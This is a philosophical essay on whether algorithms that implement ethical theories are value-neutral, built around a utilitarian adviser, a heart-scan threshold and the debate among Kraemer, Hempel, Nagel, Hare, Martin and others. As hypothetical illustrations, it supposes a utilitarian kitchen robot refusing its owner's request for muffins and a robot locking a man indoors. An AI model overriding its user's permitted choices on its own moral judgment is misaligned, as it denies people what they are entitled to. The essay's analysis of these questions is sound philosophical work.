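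This confuses ethical theories with jobs. A consequentialist doctor also wants to find diseased hearts, and in the hospital example she will choose the cautious threshold whenever she thinks a missed case is worse than nine false alarms. Kraemer and colleagues themselves want the choice to depend on how dangerous the disease is, whether it is contagious and how much a wrong diagnosis would upset the patient, all of which a consequentialist would consider.

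Deontologists need not favour false alarms. Many of them think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them, which is partly why they forbid killing one person to save five. Operating on a healthy heart harms the patient, while missing a diseased heart fails to help. A deontologist who reasons this way will lean towards the strict threshold, at least if false alarms often lead to surgery.

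Even the statistician does not always need the strict threshold. Suppose she knows that the cautious threshold catches 95 per cent of diseased patients and wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy ones. It flags 275 of the 1,000 patients. If d is the number who are really ill, then

0.95d + 0.2(1,000 − d) = 275,

which gives d = 100. The strict threshold flags 125 patients, and the same calculation with 80 and 5 per cent again gives 100. She can count the sick equally well with either. The strict threshold would help her more if she were recruiting patients for a drug trial and wanted to keep healthy people out of it.

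The scan example still works, because it only requires that people disagree about m for moral reasons. They do, but they don't divide in the way Kraemer and colleagues describe. Two utilitarians may also disagree about m, though perhaps only because they have different beliefs about how much suffering each mistake causes. Once they have accepted utilitarianism, m is largely a factual question for them.

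### A switch for the user

Kraemer and colleagues want designers to leave ethical choices to users as far as possible. They propose a switch that lets users choose whether the program favors false positives or false negatives. A doctor could favor false positives for a patient who may be gravely ill, and false negatives for a patient in good general health, who has more to fear from needless surgery. If a switch is impractical, the designer should at least tell users about the assumptions built into the program.

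A switch means designers no longer have to agree on m, but it gives them other things to disagree about, such as the default setting. Busy people often leave software as they find it, so the default may decide many diagnoses. Kraemer and colleagues recognise this and want users to choose the default too. A program could enforce that by refusing to run until somebody has made a choice, but a doctor who picks any setting just to get past the screen has hardly made an ethical decision.

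The range of settings also matters. Suppose a third threshold would miss only 1 case in the original 1,000 scans but raise 400 false alarms. Anybody who sets m above 55 would prefer it to the cautious threshold, but a two-position switch does not offer it. A designer has a reason to leave it out if they worry about overtreatment, and to include it if they worry about missed cases. A dial covering every possible threshold would avoid this dispute, but it would still treat all missed cases as equally bad, whether the patient is 30 or 90. The designer could add a dial for age and others for further differences, but users who had to set them all would be doing much of the designer's work.

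It also matters whether the dial sets the threshold or m. A doctor who sets m at 20 needs the cautious threshold in the heart clinic and the strict one in public screening, because the disease is rarer there. If she sets the threshold directly, she has to combine her values with facts about the population, which she may get wrong. She would have to supply only her values if she entered m and the program calculated the threshold. This would be a better version of the switch, provided she can put a number on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Kraemer and colleagues accept that some users will find such questions too hard.

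The doctor sets the threshold, but it affects the patient, people who might catch a contagious disease, and others waiting for the same surgeon. In mass screening, one official may set it for tens of thousands of people. The designer therefore makes a moral decision in giving this choice to the doctor rather than the patient or the health service. Martin, in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, holds firms accountable for how large a role they let individuals take in such decisions.

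Designers may even disagree about whether to have a switch. One who values doctors' judgment will include it, while one who thinks all patients have a right to the same standard of care will fix the threshold for everyone. So if the task is to diagnose heart disease, the program with the switch is still value-laden by the designer criterion. It is neutral in this respect only if the task is to diagnose heart disease at whatever trade-off the user chooses, but then whoever set the task has already decided in favour of the switch.

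### Letting users choose the theory

Some computer scientists have proposed going much further and letting users choose an entire ethical theory. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, argue that a machine with a single theory built in will conflict with everyone who holds a different one. They imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. An egoist robot, which considers only its owner's satisfaction, bakes them. A utilitarian robot refuses because of the cost to public health care.

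Their solution is a standard format for describing ethical theories to a machine. It records whom the machine acts for, who counts morally, whether actions or consequences matter, and which principles apply. They supply four ready-made theories: utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and a Christian theory based on the Ten Commandments. A user picks one and adjusts it within limits.

Those limits contain many moral decisions. The ready-made utilitarianism counts only human beings, and users cannot change this. Bentham thought that animal suffering matters, so he would have had to write a new base theory to enter his own view. The principles come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of five human needs, and users may delete needs, such as love, but not add any. The format also imposes a moral restriction that few people will object to, which is that every theory must count at least one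 kind of being, in order to rule out the view that nothing matters morally.

Rautenbach and Keet also show how much a system's behavior depends on who its user is. In one of their examples, a smart home detects that a husband is abusing his wife. The house may call the police if it acts on behalf of the family, but if it acts on behalf of the husband, it may protect him by not calling them. Letting him configure it would respect his values but leave his wife unprotected.

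A program could instead apply several theories and report what each recommends, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, finds no agreement on which theory suits which field, and describes a system called HERA that can represent several at once. HERA expresses ethical principles as logical formulas and checks them against a diagram of which actions cause which results. A person has to draw the diagram beforehand, and the system cannot revise it when circumstances change. A list of verdicts is useful to someone like Ann, who only wants advice about her Saturday, but a robot that has to act needs a way to combine them.

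One way is to let users weight the theories by their confidence in each. Suppose Ann is 70 per cent confident in hedonistic act utilitarianism and 30 per cent confident in a theory on which she should keep her promise to Ben. Jeremy's scores from its simple input screen were 1.2 for the seaside and 0.3 for helping Ben, a difference of 0.9. Weighted by Ann's confidence, the case for the seaside is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The case for helping Ben is 0.3 × w, where w is how bad it is to break a promise, measured in Jeremy's units of pleasure. The program should recommend helping Ben if w is more than 2.1.

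Neither theory supplies w. Utilitarians do not think breaking a promise is bad in itself, and the other theory does not measure wrongs in pleasure. Somebody has to set an exchange rate between the two, and Ann would probably find that harder than saying how confident she is in each theory. If the second theory forbids breaking promises absolutely, w is infinite, and even 1 per cent confidence in it would make the program recommend keeping the promise. A programmer could avoid the exchange rate by having the program follow whichever theory Ann finds more likely, but it would then recommend the seaside trip however serious the promise was. Programmers who differ about how much promises matter have reason to prefer different rules, even though Ann sets the weights herself.

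The program could also refuse to choose when the theories conflict. Tolmeijer and colleagues object to this for autonomous machines, because deciding not to act also has a moral side. The objection is weaker against a program that only gives advice, since Ann can still decide for herself.

### Five candidates and a rule for choosing among them

Peterson, who co-wrote the heart-scan paper with Kraemer and van Overveld, treats users as only one of five common answers to the question of who should set the values in an algorithm. The others are well-informed and conscientious designers, regulators, market forces and the machine itself. His own answer varies with the case. He proposes that people should set the values in each algorithm as they should in the most morally similar case where someone solves a comparable problem without an algorithm. He defends this by appeal to the principle that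 we should treat like cases alike.

The proposal has different implications for the heart program in different settings. In a clinic, the closest comparison may be a specialist who reads the scan herself and discusses the risks with her patient. That supports a switch, and perhaps giving the patient a say in how it is set. In a national screening programme, the comparison may be a health authority that tells all its specialists when to recall someone. That supports a threshold set by a regulator. Allowing for this difference gives the proposal an advantage over a general rule that users should decide, which fits the clinic much better than the screening programme.

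However, the proposal helps only to the extent that existing practice is clear. Peterson refers to how people *should* set the values in the comparable case, which may be as controversial as the algorithm. People with different values may also disagree about which case is most similar. A program that scans a whole country's hearts overnight may have no close comparison.

A program like Jeremy can be compared with several advisers Ann could have asked instead. A friend would have told her what he thought, and a priest would have applied the teaching of a church. A philosophy tutor could have told her what Bentham would have advised without agreeing with it. If the tutor is the right comparison, Jeremy's programmers should keep their own moral views out of the program and concentrate on implementing utilitarianism correctly.

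## The argument that applying a theory is neutral

Kraemer and colleagues think that programmers can do what the tutor does. They discuss decision support programs, which rank a user's options by criteria set in advance and print verdicts such as "Alternative X is the best option". They say it would be pointless to deny that these verdicts are value-judgments, but they think the algorithm behind them need not contain one. They take the same view of systems that follow a given set of ethical principles, which would include Jeremy.

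They argue for this in a few sentences. Spelled out for a program that applies an ethical theory T, the argument goes like this:

1. The designer's task is to write a program that computes what T recommends in each case.
2. Which recommendation is correct depends on T and the facts of the case, not on what the designer believes about ethics.
3. So designers with different values who take on this task are all trying to produce the same outputs.
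4. Designers who are trying to produce the same outputs have no rational reason, arising from their values, to design the algorithm differently.
5. An algorithm contains an essential value-judgment only if designers with different values would have such a reason.
6. So the algorithm is value-free, although its output is a value-judgment.

Premise 4 is false as stated, because designers who agree on what a sorting program should print may still disagree about how much energy it should use. It becomes plausible if we count only design differences that can change the output, the same restriction that let alphabetical sorting count as neutral.

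There is also a gap between 2 and 3. Suppose a teacher asks for a program that prints the name of a month with thirty days. Four answers are correct, whatever the programmer's tastes, but a programmer born in June has a reason to choose "June". Designers have to aim at the same output only if T and the facts single out one verdict. Kraemer and colleagues say that this condition holds for alphabetical order, but they don't say that it holds for decision aids. If ethical theories often leave the verdict open, as critics maintain, the argument fails at the step from 2 to 3.

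For some theories, designers may also need their own moral beliefs to find the correct verdict. Ross told people to use their intuition when duties conflict. Two followers of Ross may agree that the right weights for the duties don't depend on their opinions, and still write different programs because one thinks promises matter more than the other does. They have the same task and the same factual beliefs, and differ only in their values. Jeremy's programmers did not have this problem, because Bentham's theory requires adding up pleasure and gives no extra weight to promises.

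### Hypothetical imperatives

Kraemer and colleagues use a distinction from Kant to explain how a neutral algorithm can output a value-judgment. A hypothetical imperative states what you ought to do given a certain goal, as in their example, "Don't study philosophy if you wish to become rich". A categorical imperative states what you ought to do whatever your goals are. Kraemer and colleagues hold that decision aids produce hypothetical imperatives, because the goal comes from outside the program. On this reading, Jeremy's advice to Ann is "Go to the seaside if you wish to bring about the most pleasure". A Kantian can accept that and still think Ann should help Ben, just as someone who doesn't want to be rich can accept the advice about philosophy and still study it.

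They also use the distinction to divide a designer's work into accepting an ethical position and working out its consequences for a design. The second task isn't always mechanical. One bicycle designer told to respect sustainability might insist on recycled materials, while another might design a bicycle that lasts forty years.

The term "hypothetical imperative" fits advice about money better than it fits ethical theories. Utilitarians think Ann ought to maximise pleasure even if she would rather not, so their principle is categorical. The mismatch is even clearer with Singh's program, which tests maxims by a version of Kant's categorical imperative.

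A better version would make the theory the condition, instead of the user's wishes: *if hedonistic act utilitarianism is true*, Ann ought to go to the seaside. This is no longer a hypothetical imperative in Kant's sense, but it supports the argument just as well, because people can see what follows from a theory without believing it.

### Means, ends and standards

Philosophers of science had defended similar ideas half a century earlier. Hempel (1960), in *Science and Human Values*, asks whether research could show that it is better to bring up children permissively. Careful studies might find that strict upbringing makes children resentful and anxious and stunts their creativity, while permissive upbringing makes them happier and more self-reliant. Hempel thinks such studies would show only that permissive upbringing is better *if* children are to become happy and creative. He calls this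 an instrumental judgment of value. It amounts to the claim that an action is, certainly or probably, enough to achieve a goal or necessary for achieving it, and people can make that claim without words like "good" or "ought". A categorical judgment of value, such as "Killing is evil", expresses a standard of conduct, and Hempel thinks no observation can confirm or refute it.

Kraemer and colleagues call a decision aid's verdict a value-judgment, though a hypothetical one. Hempel would go further and restate it as a factual claim about means and ends. On that reading, a neutral algorithm can produce the verdict just as it can produce a weather forecast.

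But Hempel only partly supports this argument. He imagines consulting Laplace's demon, a being that knows all the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, and so can foresee everything. The demon could tell Ann exactly how each of her options would turn out for everybody, but she would still have to decide which set of consequences was best. The program Jeremy performs this step when it ranks the consequences Ann supplies.

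Hempel also says that mathematical methods of decision require categorical valuation, both in assigning utilities to outcomes and in choosing a decision rule. When the village committee had a 70 per cent chance of a dry evening, the park had an expected utility of 5.5 and the hall 5, so maximising expected utility favoured the park. The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours the hall, because its worst outcome is 5 and the park's is −5. Hempel thinks such rules may reflect different degrees of caution and optimism. A defender of neutrality therefore has to say that the theory already specifies the utilities and the rule, or that whoever ordered the program has already chosen them.

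In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, Nagel distinguishes two kinds of value judgment, and the distinction can also apply to the ranking. An animal is anaemic if it has fewer red blood cells than normal. A vet who decides that a dog is anaemic compares it with a standard, which Nagel calls a characterising value judgment. If she adds that anaemia is bad, she makes an appraising one. She can characterise the dog as anaemic without appraising its condition, but she can't judge its anaemia to be bad unless she thinks it is anaemic.

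In Nagel's terms, "the seaside is right by Bentham's standard" characterises Ann's trip, while "the seaside is right" appraises it. Nagel's distinction suits ethical theories better than Hempel's, which is framed in terms of means and ends. Singh's program, for instance, tests whether a maxim meets a standard, not whether an act is a good way to reach a further goal.

Nagel admits that characterising can be hard. The normal number of red cells is somewhat vague, and a sociologist deciding whether a community's attitude to its gods is mercenary may have only a general impression to rely on. He also admits that people normally use many words both to characterise and to appraise. People who call an act cruel usually describe and condemn it at once, and a physicist who calls a pump inefficient is also criticising it. Jeremy's users might likewise take "right" as an appraisal, even if its designers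 meant only to characterise.

Some critics object that people care about means as well as ends, so even statements about means are not value-free. Nagel replies with the example of a man who needs a car and can borrow the money from a bank, or from friends without interest. He prefers the bank because he dislikes owing his friends favours. His preference determines his choice, but it remains true that either loan would get him the car.

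This reply works for a program that lists ways to pay for a car, but a program that recommends one of them needs to know what else the man cares about. A designer who hasn't asked him may rely on her own views about debt and friendship. Jeremy avoids this difficulty because a hedonistic utilitarian counts the discomfort of owing a favour like any other displeasure.

Hempel thought that categorical value-judgments are neither true nor false, a view called noncognitivism. Franco, in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, finds similar views behind Hempel's, Nagel's and Herbert Feigl's arguments that science is neutral, and asks whether those arguments depend on them. The argument about programs doesn't depend on noncognitivism, because someone who thinks utilitarianism is factually true can agree with a Kantian about what utilitarianism implies for Ann's Saturday. As Feigl observed,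 people can accept that an action achieves some end and still reject the end.

Franco is less confident that science is neutral. Robert Alexander argued in 1974 that it is, because scientists fulfil their aims by making empirical statements, whatever value-judgments turn out to be. Franco thinks this argument fails because of inductive risk. Programmers run a similar risk when they declare that a program computes what T recommends. A programmer who fears that wrong advice could ruin somebody's life has a reason to test the program for longer, and may find mistakes that a less worried colleague would miss. This hardly matters for Jeremy, because anyone can check its sums by hand.

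### Speaking for a view one does not hold

In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) compares a decision to a syllogism, an argument with two premises. One premise is a principle, such as "Never say what is false", and the other states what the person would in fact be doing. In Ann's case, the principle is Bentham's, the facts are her predictions, and Jeremy draws the conclusion. People can draw conclusions from premises they reject. But Hare also thinks that people who say "you ought" are normally prescribing, or telling someone to do something, and that if they are sincere, they intend that person to do it. So he needs to explain how anyone can say "you ought" without endorsing the advice.

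Hare explains that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas. *Logic, Fact and Representation* (Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1993) quotes his example, "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos". A speaker may mean only that a standard accepted by people in general, or by people of a certain kind, requires the visit. Hare holds that this is not a value-judgment. Jeremy's verdict fits the description if the people of a certain kind are utilitarians.

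Hare thought that moral words can gradually take on an inverted-commas sense as someone's standards become fixed and lose their force. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts this, because on Hare's own theory a speaker seems to be either prescribing or describing, with nothing in between. The opposite change matters more for Jeremy. Ann may at first treat its advice as a curiosity and, after it has served her well for a few weekends, simply do what it recommends.

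Hare later discussed actors, who give orders without wanting anyone to carry them out. The audience understands this because the actors are on a stage. He had heard that actors therefore agree on some word other than "Fire!" to shout if a real fire breaks out. Jeremy has no stage, so its designers would have to give users some other sign, for example by printing "According to hedonistic act utilitarianism" above every verdict.

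McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, quotes an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz that is even closer to Jeremy. An Orthodox Jew who doesn't know Jewish law very well asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it what he should do. The friend tells him, though both know the friend doesn't think the man really ought to do it. Raz calls such statements detached. The friend is telling the man what he should do, not just reporting what rabbis believe, but he speaks from a point of view he doesn't accept.

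Philosophers disagree about how detached statements work. McBride analyses them as conditionals in which "ought" applies to the whole conditional. Roughly, the man ought to make sure that, if he accepts rabbinical law, he does as it requires. He could comply either by obeying the law or by no longer accepting it. If Jeremy's verdicts work like this, they contain a small value-judgment, that people ought to live up to the theories they accept. A Kantian might reject that judgment and prefer utilitarians to be inconsistent. Landay argues that Raz's account fails, and that the problem it addresses rests on a conceptual error. The neutrality argument requires only that the friend can give the correct answer without converting, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

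### "What is right" and "what the theory implies"

The friend also had to understand what the man was asking. If the man had wanted to know what was really right, the friend would have given a different answer, or at least a different kind of answer. The same words can express either kind. *Legal Statements* distinguishes norms from descriptions of norms, and gives the example "you cannot park here", which a speaker may say without meaning to guide anyone's behaviour.

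By the designer criterion, Jeremy's neutrality depends on which question its designers set out to answer. If a client orders a program that works out what hedonistic act utilitarianism implies, a utilitarian, a follower of Ross and a Kantian would all have reason to write Jeremy. But if the client orders a program that works out what is right, only the utilitarian would. The follower of Ross would have reason to write W.D., and the Kantian something like Singh's program. Jeremy is value-laden in the second case, although its code is the same.

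Kraemer and colleagues say that the algorithm in a decision aid can be value-free "when taken in isolation". This is hard to reconcile with their criterion, which compares designers who are solving the same problem. Code taken in isolation has no problem to solve until somebody specifies what it is for.

People may disagree about whether applying an ethical theory is neutral. Suppose a hospital orders a utilitarian calculator and installs it on the wards under the name "Ethics Adviser", and the nurses treat its answers as what is right. The programmers knew nothing of this, so their task was neutral, and it was the managers who made a value judgment by choosing that name. If the programmers had chosen it themselves, it would be much harder for them to say that they were only working out what utilitarianism implies.

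An opponent may reply that any program is neutral if its task is described conveniently. Even the heart program is neutral if its task is to call diseased exactly the patients its own threshold picks out. But nobody would set that task unless they already had the program, whereas philosophers were asking what utilitarianism implies, and could get the answer wrong, long before anyone could write Jeremy. The difference isn't always so clear. If a health authority publishes a cut-off for heart disease and commissions a program to apply it, that is a genuine task too, and a program that does only that is neutral by the designer criterion. This seems right, because the authority has made the value-judgment and the programmer has no say in it.

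### Refusal and sabotage

A Kantian who thinks utilitarianism is dangerous has a reason not to write Jeremy at all. This does not make Jeremy value-laden by the designer criterion, which concerns whether designers would have reason to design the algorithm *differently*. If refusals counted, even alphabetical sorting would be value-laden, since a pacifist may refuse to sort names for an army.

Sabotage is harder to dismiss. The Kantian could take the job and secretly add a line that subtracts 10 points from any action that breaks a promise. With the simple input screen, Ann's trip to the seaside would then score −8.8 instead of 1.2, and the program would recommend helping Ben, which scores 0.3. The Kantian would have designed the algorithm differently because of her values, and those values may have given her an excellent reason to do so.

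The obvious reply is that the saboteur has not solved the same problem. The client asked what utilitarianism implies, and utilitarianism does not imply that Ann should help Ben. Two designers of the heart program who choose different thresholds can both truthfully tell the hospital that they have written a program to diagnose heart disease, but the saboteur has to lie, or at least keep quiet, about what she has done.

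This reply doesn't cover every kind of sabotage. When Jeremy lists tied actions, the Kantian could make it put the one that keeps a promise first, knowing that busy people read only the first line. She could also add a note that many philosophers reject utilitarianism, which a committed utilitarian would have reason to leave out. In both cases the client still gets what utilitarianism implies, and she has nothing to hide. Kraemer and colleagues could say that the list's order and the note belong to the presentation, not the algorithm. But a user may act differently because of them, so it would be safer for the client to specify both when ordering the algorithm.

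People who reject a theory don't always have a reason to sabotage it. Jeremy's makers, for example, implemented utilitarianism even though they rejected it. A critic may even want the most faithful version possible, to show people what the theory would require of them.

### Choosing the theory

Somebody chose hedonistic act utilitarianism for Jeremy, and may have chosen it for moral reasons. Defenders of neutral science usually answer this kind of point by saying that choosing a problem is not part of solving it, an answer Rudner took seriously. Hempel agrees that scientists' values help explain what scientists study, but thinks that a judgment such as "it is good to ascertain the truth" can't support a hypothesis about a belt of radiation around the earth. Nagel likewise imagines a social scientist who values free markets and therefore studies how they survive. His liking for markets is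 not part of his evidence. In the same way, the reasons for choosing utilitarianism have no bearing on whether 1.2 is greater than 0.3.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the social scientist's love of markets need not appear in his conclusions, while Bentham's principle is in the step of Jeremy's code that picks the largest total. The theory is one of the premises in Hare's syllogism, not the topic.

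A defender can reply that a premise may be only a supposition. A mathematician who begins a proof with "Suppose there is a largest prime number" doesn't assert that statement, and intends to refute it. A programmer can likewise put Bentham's principle into Jeremy's code without asserting it. Whoever asked for a utilitarian program may have made a value-judgment, and so may Ann if she follows its advice, but the programmer need not have made one.

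The order is harder to separate from the work when the same people do both, as Jeremy's makers did when they chose the theory and wrote the code. Still, a client could have chosen the theory, and a programmer who had never heard of Bentham could have written the same program from a precise specification. So the choice of theory belongs to the order, even when the people who make it also write the code.

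This doesn't free programmers from responsibility. Kraemer and colleagues point out that designers can be morally responsible for algorithms that contain no essential value-judgment, for instance when a faulty one causes a fatal accident. A programmer who writes a flawless utilitarian program for a government that plans to use it against a minority can't excuse herself by saying the algorithm is neutral. Martin, who calls algorithms value-laden because of their effects on people, would deny that it is neutral.

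### Reasoning that users cannot follow

Kraemer and colleagues add a puzzling exception in their seventh footnote. Some decision aids use reasoning too complicated for users to follow, perhaps because following it would take too long. Users can then only accept or ignore the program's suggestion. Kraemer and colleagues say this makes the algorithm value-laden.

This does not follow from their criterion. Suppose a city council uses Jeremy to decide whether to build a hospital that would affect 200,000 people. At ten seconds a person, checking the total for one option by hand would take more than three weeks without a break. Ann could check hers in a minute. By the footnote's reasoning, the algorithm is value-laden for the council and neutral for Ann. But both use the same program, and designers with different values have no more reason to disagree about it in the council's case than in Ann's.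 The footnote's reasoning would also threaten the neutrality of alphabetical sorting, since few people would want to check a list of a million names.

One way to reconcile the two is to say that designers disagree about whether helping users understand a program matters enough to justify making it slower. That would make both the fast program and the slow one value-laden, because the disagreement bears on the choice of either. If only differences in output can make a program value-laden, neither program is value-laden on this ground, unless the explanation is part of the output.

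Perhaps Kraemer and colleagues were thinking of who makes the decision. They call a program less value-laden when it reports its own reliability because this moves some of the responsibility to the user. A program that nobody can follow takes responsibility away from the user. The worry is reasonable, but it involves a different idea of value-ladenness, one that, unlike the designer criterion, comes in degrees and depends on the user.

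The footnote also overstates how helpless users are. The council could test the program on cases small enough to check by hand, change the inputs to see what happens, or hire somebody to write a second program and compare the results. Users also don't have to follow the arithmetic to know which theory a verdict comes from. Most people can't check their tax software, but they know that it applies the tax code and not the programmer's idea of a fair tax.

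Users can ignore a decision aid, but Kraemer and colleagues extend their claim to systems that *behave* in accordance with ethical principles, such as the household robot Utilibot. By the designer criterion this makes no difference, provided the task is to build a robot that does what utilitarianism recommends. But hypothetical imperatives, inverted commas and detached statements are ways of saying something without endorsing it, and there is no similar way of doing something to a person. Raz's Catholic friend can tell a man what rabbinical law requires without accepting it, but he could hardly claim the same detachment if he locked the man in his house to make him keep the Sabbath.

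## Defining value-ladenness by purpose, by effect and by reasons

Some philosophers think an algorithm's purpose, or its effect on people when somebody uses it, is enough to make it value-laden, whether or not the programmers kept their own opinions out of the code. For example, a robot that locks a man in his house stops him from leaving, whatever its programmers think about the Sabbath.

Martin defends a view of this kind, focusing mainly on programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Martin calls algorithms value-laden because they create moral consequences, reinforce or undercut ethical principles, and enable or diminish people's rights and dignity. Algorithms also change who does what in a decision. When a bank buys a program that approves loans, the loan officer may have little left to do except tell applicants they were rejected.

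This account combines two criteria. An algorithm is value-laden under the effect criterion if its use has morally significant consequences, and under the purpose criterion if somebody designed it to carry out a morally significant task. Martin's remarks about consequences, rights and dignity fit the effect criterion. The remark about roles is closer to the purpose criterion, because a firm usually decides in advance which part of a decision its program will take over. Undercutting a principle could fit either criterion or neither. A hiring program that ranks applicants by their fathers' jobs conflicts with equal opportunity even if no employer ever uses it.

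The criteria of purpose and effect can give different results. A program has a moral purpose but no effects if a charity orders it to match kidney donors with patients, then goes bankrupt before anyone runs it. If a clinic with too little vaccine uses a program written for shuffling songs to pick the patients who get a dose, the program has grave effects even though its designer had no moral purpose in mind.

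### A moral purpose

The purpose criterion gives the quickest argument that every program implementing an ethical theory is value-laden. Working out what somebody ought to do is surely a morally significant task, and people design programs like Jeremy, the utilitarian adviser, to do it. So by this criterion we can tell that Jeremy is value-laden without looking at its code.

The argument is weaker once "morally significant" is made precise. It can mean that a task has a moral subject or that the task is morally important. Advising Ann about her Saturday has a moral subject but isn't very important, while calculating the dose of a heart drug is important but involves no moral concepts. If a moral subject is enough, a textbook chapter on Bentham is value-laden too, even if its author disagrees with him. Kraemer and colleagues could accept that Jeremy is value-laden in this sense, since they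 already grant that its verdicts are value-judgments. If the task must be morally important, Jeremy may be neutral when Ann uses it as intended for her weekends, and value-laden when a government orders a copy to ration medicine.

The second reading also allows identical programs to differ in value-ladenness. Suppose two programmers write the same alphabetical sorting routine, one for a library catalogue and the other for a list of people the police will arrest. The second routine has a morally significant purpose and the first hardly has one. That distinction makes sense for the two jobs, but it is odd to apply it to the algorithms, which match line by line.

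### Effects on people

By the effect criterion, Jeremy becomes value-laden when Ann follows its advice and goes to the seaside, leaving Ben to carry his sofa alone. If she had read the advice but helped Ben anyway, Jeremy would have had hardly any effects.

Alphabetical sorting can also affect people's interests. Suppose a council hears objections to a new road in alphabetical order and runs out of time at N. Mrs Young, who lives next to the planned junction, never gets to speak. The sorting program helped deprive her of a hearing, so it is value-laden by the effect criterion. Almost any program that people use will affect somebody's interests at some point, and by this criterion it can become value-laden years after the programmer finished it, without any change to the code.

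One could count only effects that a designer should have foreseen. General-purpose sorting would then mostly count as value-neutral, and whether Jeremy did would depend on how many of its users were likely to follow its advice. This criterion is better for deciding what designers owe to the people their programs affect, which is Martin's aim. It is less useful for finding out whether anyone can implement utilitarianism without taking a moral stand, because a perfectly faithful implementation may have terrible effects if utilitarianism is false.

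### What designers have to answer for

Martin concludes that firms are responsible for the values in their algorithms and for the roles they leave to people. A firm that designs an algorithm so that individuals cannot take responsibility within a decision should be accountable for the ethical implications of the algorithm in use.

Jeremy leaves Ann with a lot of responsibility, since she thinks of the options, predicts everyone's feelings and decides what to do. A version that messaged Ben to cancel her help as soon as it finished its sum would do the same arithmetic, but its designers would have taken the decision away from Ann and, by Martin's principle, should answer for Ben's lost Saturday. Adding a "Confirm" button wouldn't change that if Ann had only one second to press it, or had to press it to see the result, because she would have no more of a role than before.

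The principle doesn't need the premise that algorithms are value-laden. Suppose a faulty sorting program drops every surname with an apostrophe, so Mrs O'Neill never gets an invitation to cancer screening. The programmer made no value-judgment about people called O'Neill, but is to blame if she skipped the tests that would have revealed the fault. Kraemer and colleagues agree that designers can be responsible for value-free algorithms. Conversely, a team that sets the threshold in a heart scan after careful thought has made a value-judgment, but may have done nothing wrong.

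Martin still has a practical reason to insist on value-ladenness, because firms may use neutrality as an excuse. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's page *Kirsten Martin*, Martin argues in a later chapter that recognising the biases in an algorithm's design helps to identify what the company behind it is responsible for. That seems right but incomplete, because a firm that pleads neutrality is wrong to treat it as an excuse even if its algorithm is unbiased. If the algorithm is biased, the firm is also wrong to call it neutral.

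### Do artefacts carry values?

Philosophers have also argued about whether guns, bridges and razors are value-neutral. Defenders of the neutrality thesis hold that technology itself has no values and that only the people who make or use it do. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) discusses the best-known defence, by the philosopher Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 paper borrows the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill".

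Pitt offers two arguments. The first is that we can see only matter in an artefact, not values. As Swoboda and Lauwaert reply, this takes the word "laden" too literally, since hardly anyone thinks values are physically attached to a bridge. His second argument is better. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. A bridge endorses nothing and makes no decisions. According to a famous and disputed story, the New York planner Robert Moses had bridges built in a way that discriminated against black people. Pitt thinks that even if the story is true, it is evidence only of Moses's values.

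Martin Peterson, who proposed the designer criterion with Kraemer and van Overveld, has also argued, with Andreas Spahn, that technical artefacts are never moral agents. These positions are consistent because the criterion concerns people's reasons for designing an algorithm one way rather than another. An algorithm can therefore be value-laden without wanting or endorsing anything.

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, restates the neutrality thesis as a testable claim. The thesis, quoted in full in a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is that a new technology can have bad consequences only if its users have vicious preferences, or have decent preferences and act out of ignorance. It can have good consequences on balance only if they have decent preferences, or have vicious ones and act out of ignorance. A murder with a gun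 is therefore consistent with this thesis, though it would make the gun value-laden by the effect criterion.

Morrow rejects the thesis because technology makes some actions easier. Industrial trawlers let people empty a sea of fish, which they could hardly do with rods. The fish can disappear even if each owner wants only a decent income and knows exactly what the trawler does. A similar problem can arise for a single person over time, as when videos that start at once make it harder to practise the piano.

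IEET's commentary accepts much of this but doubts that the users are always innocent. A fisherman who knows that the fish stock is collapsing, and why, deserves some blame if he keeps fishing. The commentary also objects that the clause about ignorance makes neutrality too easy to defend. Doctors and patients didn't know that thalidomide would harm unborn children, but it seems strange to call the drug neutral for that reason. It would be better to excuse the technology only when the users' ignorance was their own fault.

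Jeremy might fail Morrow's test. Suppose everyone in Ann's town starts to use it, and it often recommends breaking a small promise because one broken promise causes only mild annoyance. After a year, nobody in the town relies on promises. The users were decent people who wanted good advice, and they may have seen the problem coming, as the fishermen did. A careful utilitarian would count the damage to trust, but the damage from each broken promise is too small to register on a five-level scale. Sorting has a similar effect on a smaller scale. When customers look for plumbers in an alphabetical directory, every plumber has a reason to choose a name like "AAA Plumbing", and once they all do, none of them gains. But alphabetical directories do far more good than harm, so this refutes their neutrality only if every bad effect counts.

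Unlike Morrow's test, which ignores the designer, van de Poel's (2020) account in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* makes the designer essential, because an AI system embodies a value as a result of design activities intended to embed it. The designers needn't hold the value. Jeremy's makers reject utilitarianism, but they deliberately built a program that favours the greatest balance of pleasure, so it may well embody that value. Frogsort, the sorting method designed to save memory and energy, could embody sustainability, even though an older method with the same output doesn't.

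Swoboda and Lauwaert report that critics object to the requirement of intention. For example, the people who wrote the drug-dosing program took the male body as standard, but nobody intended to give women too much. On van de Poel's account, the program therefore embodies no bias against women, although anyone who knew the facts about metabolism could predict the result from its formula. The critics would say that this predictability is enough for the program to embody a bias. Swoboda and Lauwaert don't take sides, but they share the critics' idea that a technology is value-laden if its design gives people good reason to expect effects in line with some value.

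### Game-playing agents with a conscience

Swoboda and Lauwaert think that AI undermines Pitt's better argument, because some AI systems do make decisions. They focus on artificial agents, which are programs that pursue goals in some environment without constant human supervision. Such an agent chooses actions that bring it closer to its goal, which they count as a preferred state of affairs. They conclude that an agent can embody moral values if it also contains a model of morality that ranks its options.

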